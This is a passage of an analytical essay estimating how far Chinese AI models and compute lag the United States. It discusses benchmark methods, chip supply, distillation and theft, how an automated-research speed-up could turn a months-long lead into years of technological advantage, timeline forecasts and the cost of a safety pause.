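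The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap in April, when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its statistical method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

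On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, it looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its nine tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, because both models got nearly everything right. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

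*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes by accident if its questions end up in the training data. Old tests also stop showing a lead once every good model passes them, so the research firm SemiAnalysis scores models against the best result of their own period. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks.

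A single average can also understate the gap in the skills that matter most in war. Raschka puts Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, only 95 days behind at its release. But in a joint American and British test of hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

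The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. All of these cyber results predate Moonshot's release of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed since.

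A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a later version of the same Chinese model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Unreleased models and computing power

All these comparisons use public models, but laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, as Raschka points out. If an American company released a model four months after building it and a Chinese company released its model after one month, the real gap would be three months longer than the measured one. The real gap would be shorter than the measured one if the Chinese company waited longer than the American one. Private models matter most for an AGI lead, because a company would probably use its best model for AI research before selling it.

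The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia, and they think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

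The AI computing power added worldwide each year has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Given these ratios, Huawei would need about three and a half years to reach Nvidia's present output if its own output grew at that rate, and Nvidia's output would have grown in the meantime.

China's models are therefore much closer to America's than its chips are. This is partly because a company can train a good model with a small share of the world's chips, especially if others have already shown what works. But a company automating its research would want to run as many artificial researchers as it could, each on its own chips, so the chip shortage might slow China much more after AGI than it does now.

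China also uses chips outside its borders, so a count of deliveries by country understates how many it uses. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on a Russian trade site, reports that Chinese use of foreign cloud services is equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think its rapid building of power plants could help narrow the gap, though power is of little use for AI without chips.

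### Ways to catch up

The easiest way for a rival to catch up is to read published research. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies everywhere built on it. Laboratories now keep more of their methods secret, but rivals still benefit from seeing a new model do something they didn't know was possible.

Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. This is much cheaper than discovering everything independently, but it works only while outsiders can query the better model. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved simultaneously to block distillation, chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. It forecasts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months. *Beijing's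 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit.

The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) disputes the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation. It points out that Moonshot improved Kimi after American companies had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot credits this progress to its own new designs. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese laboratories can do original work, but it does not show how much they had already gained from American models or how they will manage once all three restrictions take effect.

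Hiring and theft would matter most if the leader kept its AGI secret, because rivals could not read about it or query it. An engineer who changes employers remembers which experiments failed, and published papers rarely include that information. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. A rival that stole the finished model could start using it within days, whereas one that stole only a training method would still need the chips and time to carry it out.

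### What six months could be worth

A lead of a few months might not matter in war at the normal pace of research, but it could if AI made research much faster. Suppose the leader automates AI and weapons research six months before its rival, and that research then runs at ten times its normal speed. The leader makes five years of ordinary progress in those six months. If the rival then speeds up equally, its lag of about six months still amounts to roughly five years of ordinary progress.

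The table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the rival stands two years after the leader's research speeds up.

| Case | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Behind in time | Behind in technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10 times | 10 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| Slower takeoff | 3 times | 3 times | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Faster takeoff | 30 times | 30 times | 6 months | 15 years |
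| Rival has fewer chips | 10 times | 5 times | 15 months | 12.5 years |
| Early sabotage stops the leader's research for 4 months | 10 times | 10 times | 2 months | 1.7 years |
| Leader's sabotage delays the rival by another year | 10 times | 10 times | 18 months | 15 years |

Sabotage or theft can change the result as much as a large difference in research speed. A rival that stole the leader's model after two months would be 1.7 years behind in technology, the same as if it had stopped the leader's research for four months.

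The leader also has to turn its research into weapons. If forces need two years to test, build and learn to use what the AI designs, the leader's first new weapons arrive in quantity in month 24. The rival, which reached the same AI in month 6, gets its own weapons in month 30 if it is equally quick. The leader therefore has the only such weapons for six months, and when they arrive the rival has already had advanced AI for a year and a half, long enough to prepare countermeasures.

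After month 30, the leader could keep a five-year advantage if both sides continued to introduce newer designs with the same delay. But research at ten times normal speed advances ten months every month, and no factory can change its products that often. The leader would have to choose between building an early design soon and waiting for a much better one.

The gap also closes when the acceleration ends. If research ran short of new discoveries after 20 years' worth of progress, the leader would reach that point in month 24 and the rival in month 30. The rival would catch up in knowledge just as its own first weapons arrived. The calculation also assumes weapons research could speed up as much as AI research, which is doubtful while tests take as long as they do now.

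### Gradual takeoff and fast followers

Christiano saw little reason to expect a decisive advantage if AI improved gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed with this common view in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a soft takeoff, progress speeds up over years instead of days or weeks. Kokotajlo argued that a leader can stay the same amount of time ahead while progress gets faster, which keeps widening the technological gap.

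If research runs at twice its normal speed in one year, five times the next year and ten times the year after, a steady six-month lead is worth one year of ordinary progress, then two and a half, then five. The lead can grow in this way without a sudden jump. But for a six-month lead to match the 20- to 30-year gap that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War, research would have to run at 40 to 60 times its normal speed.

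*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a stronger version of the argument, whose supporters expect the gap to grow in calendar time as well, because the leader's better AI also does better AI research. In a pitch to investors quoted in the paper, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Kimi K3.1 Pro's score shows no sign yet that the gap is growing in this way, but AI has only recently begun to speed up research substantially.

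The main objection is that followers can move faster than leaders because they know which approaches work and can skip the failures. If a follower halved its delay every time research doubled in speed, the technological gap would not widen.

By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. The delays show no clear trend, although Epoch AI finds that models have improved faster since late 2024. The lack of a trend fits Kokotajlo's assumption of a steady calendar lead better than the hope that followers will automatically speed up. But four models are very little evidence, and they come from years when the leaders sold access to their best work. A leader would be harder to follow if it stopped selling that access.

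### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project expects this to become a practical question soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

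The most important evidence for the forecast is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's range would put that factor between roughly 1.2 and 2.5. At 1.7, a six-month lead is worth about ten months of ordinary progress, far less than the five years in the example.

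They made forecasts by extending several trends and adjusting an existing model to match METR's estimate. The adjusted model's middle forecast is February 2027, while a projection from developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Both depend on recent trends continuing. Developers may exaggerate this help, and most of the simpler methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which would make the date earlier.

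The group's forecasts have moved a great deal within a year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this to about 75 percent.
- In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
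- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, they sharply shortened their forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they now infer. A method that underestimated the current acceleration by so much may also be wrong about next year, in either direction.

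In RAND Europe's more cautious review, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible period for AGI to emerge, or possibly earlier. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models, then checked whether shortages of chips, data or new methods would prevent such progress. They drew on about 300 sources, mostly from the past five years and almost all in English. They stopped collecting sources in November 2025, so the review leaves out everything that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

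Answers to expert surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Researchers who know how to build AI may also have no special skill at predicting its progress.

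Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. A superhuman AI researcher might still be poor at other work, so it could arrive years before AGI as RAND Europe defines it. The earlier event matters more for the length of a lead because research would start to accelerate then. Its date also affects which country benefits, since the United States will still have far more chips in 2027, but by the late 2030s China will have had another decade to build its own.

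### Slowing down on purpose

The leader might want to use part of its lead for safety work instead of going faster. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If only the United States paused, it would lose part of its lead. In the basic example, three months of extra safety work would cut the lead to three months and the technological gap from five years to two and a half. The same pause would use up nearly all of today's lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, which Raschka measures at 93 days.

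A pause would reduce the United States' lead only slightly if China joined it and each side could verify that the other had stopped. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained such an AI in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. An American company that used a pause to secure its models could lose three months of its lead and still be further ahead than one that kept going and had its work stolen.
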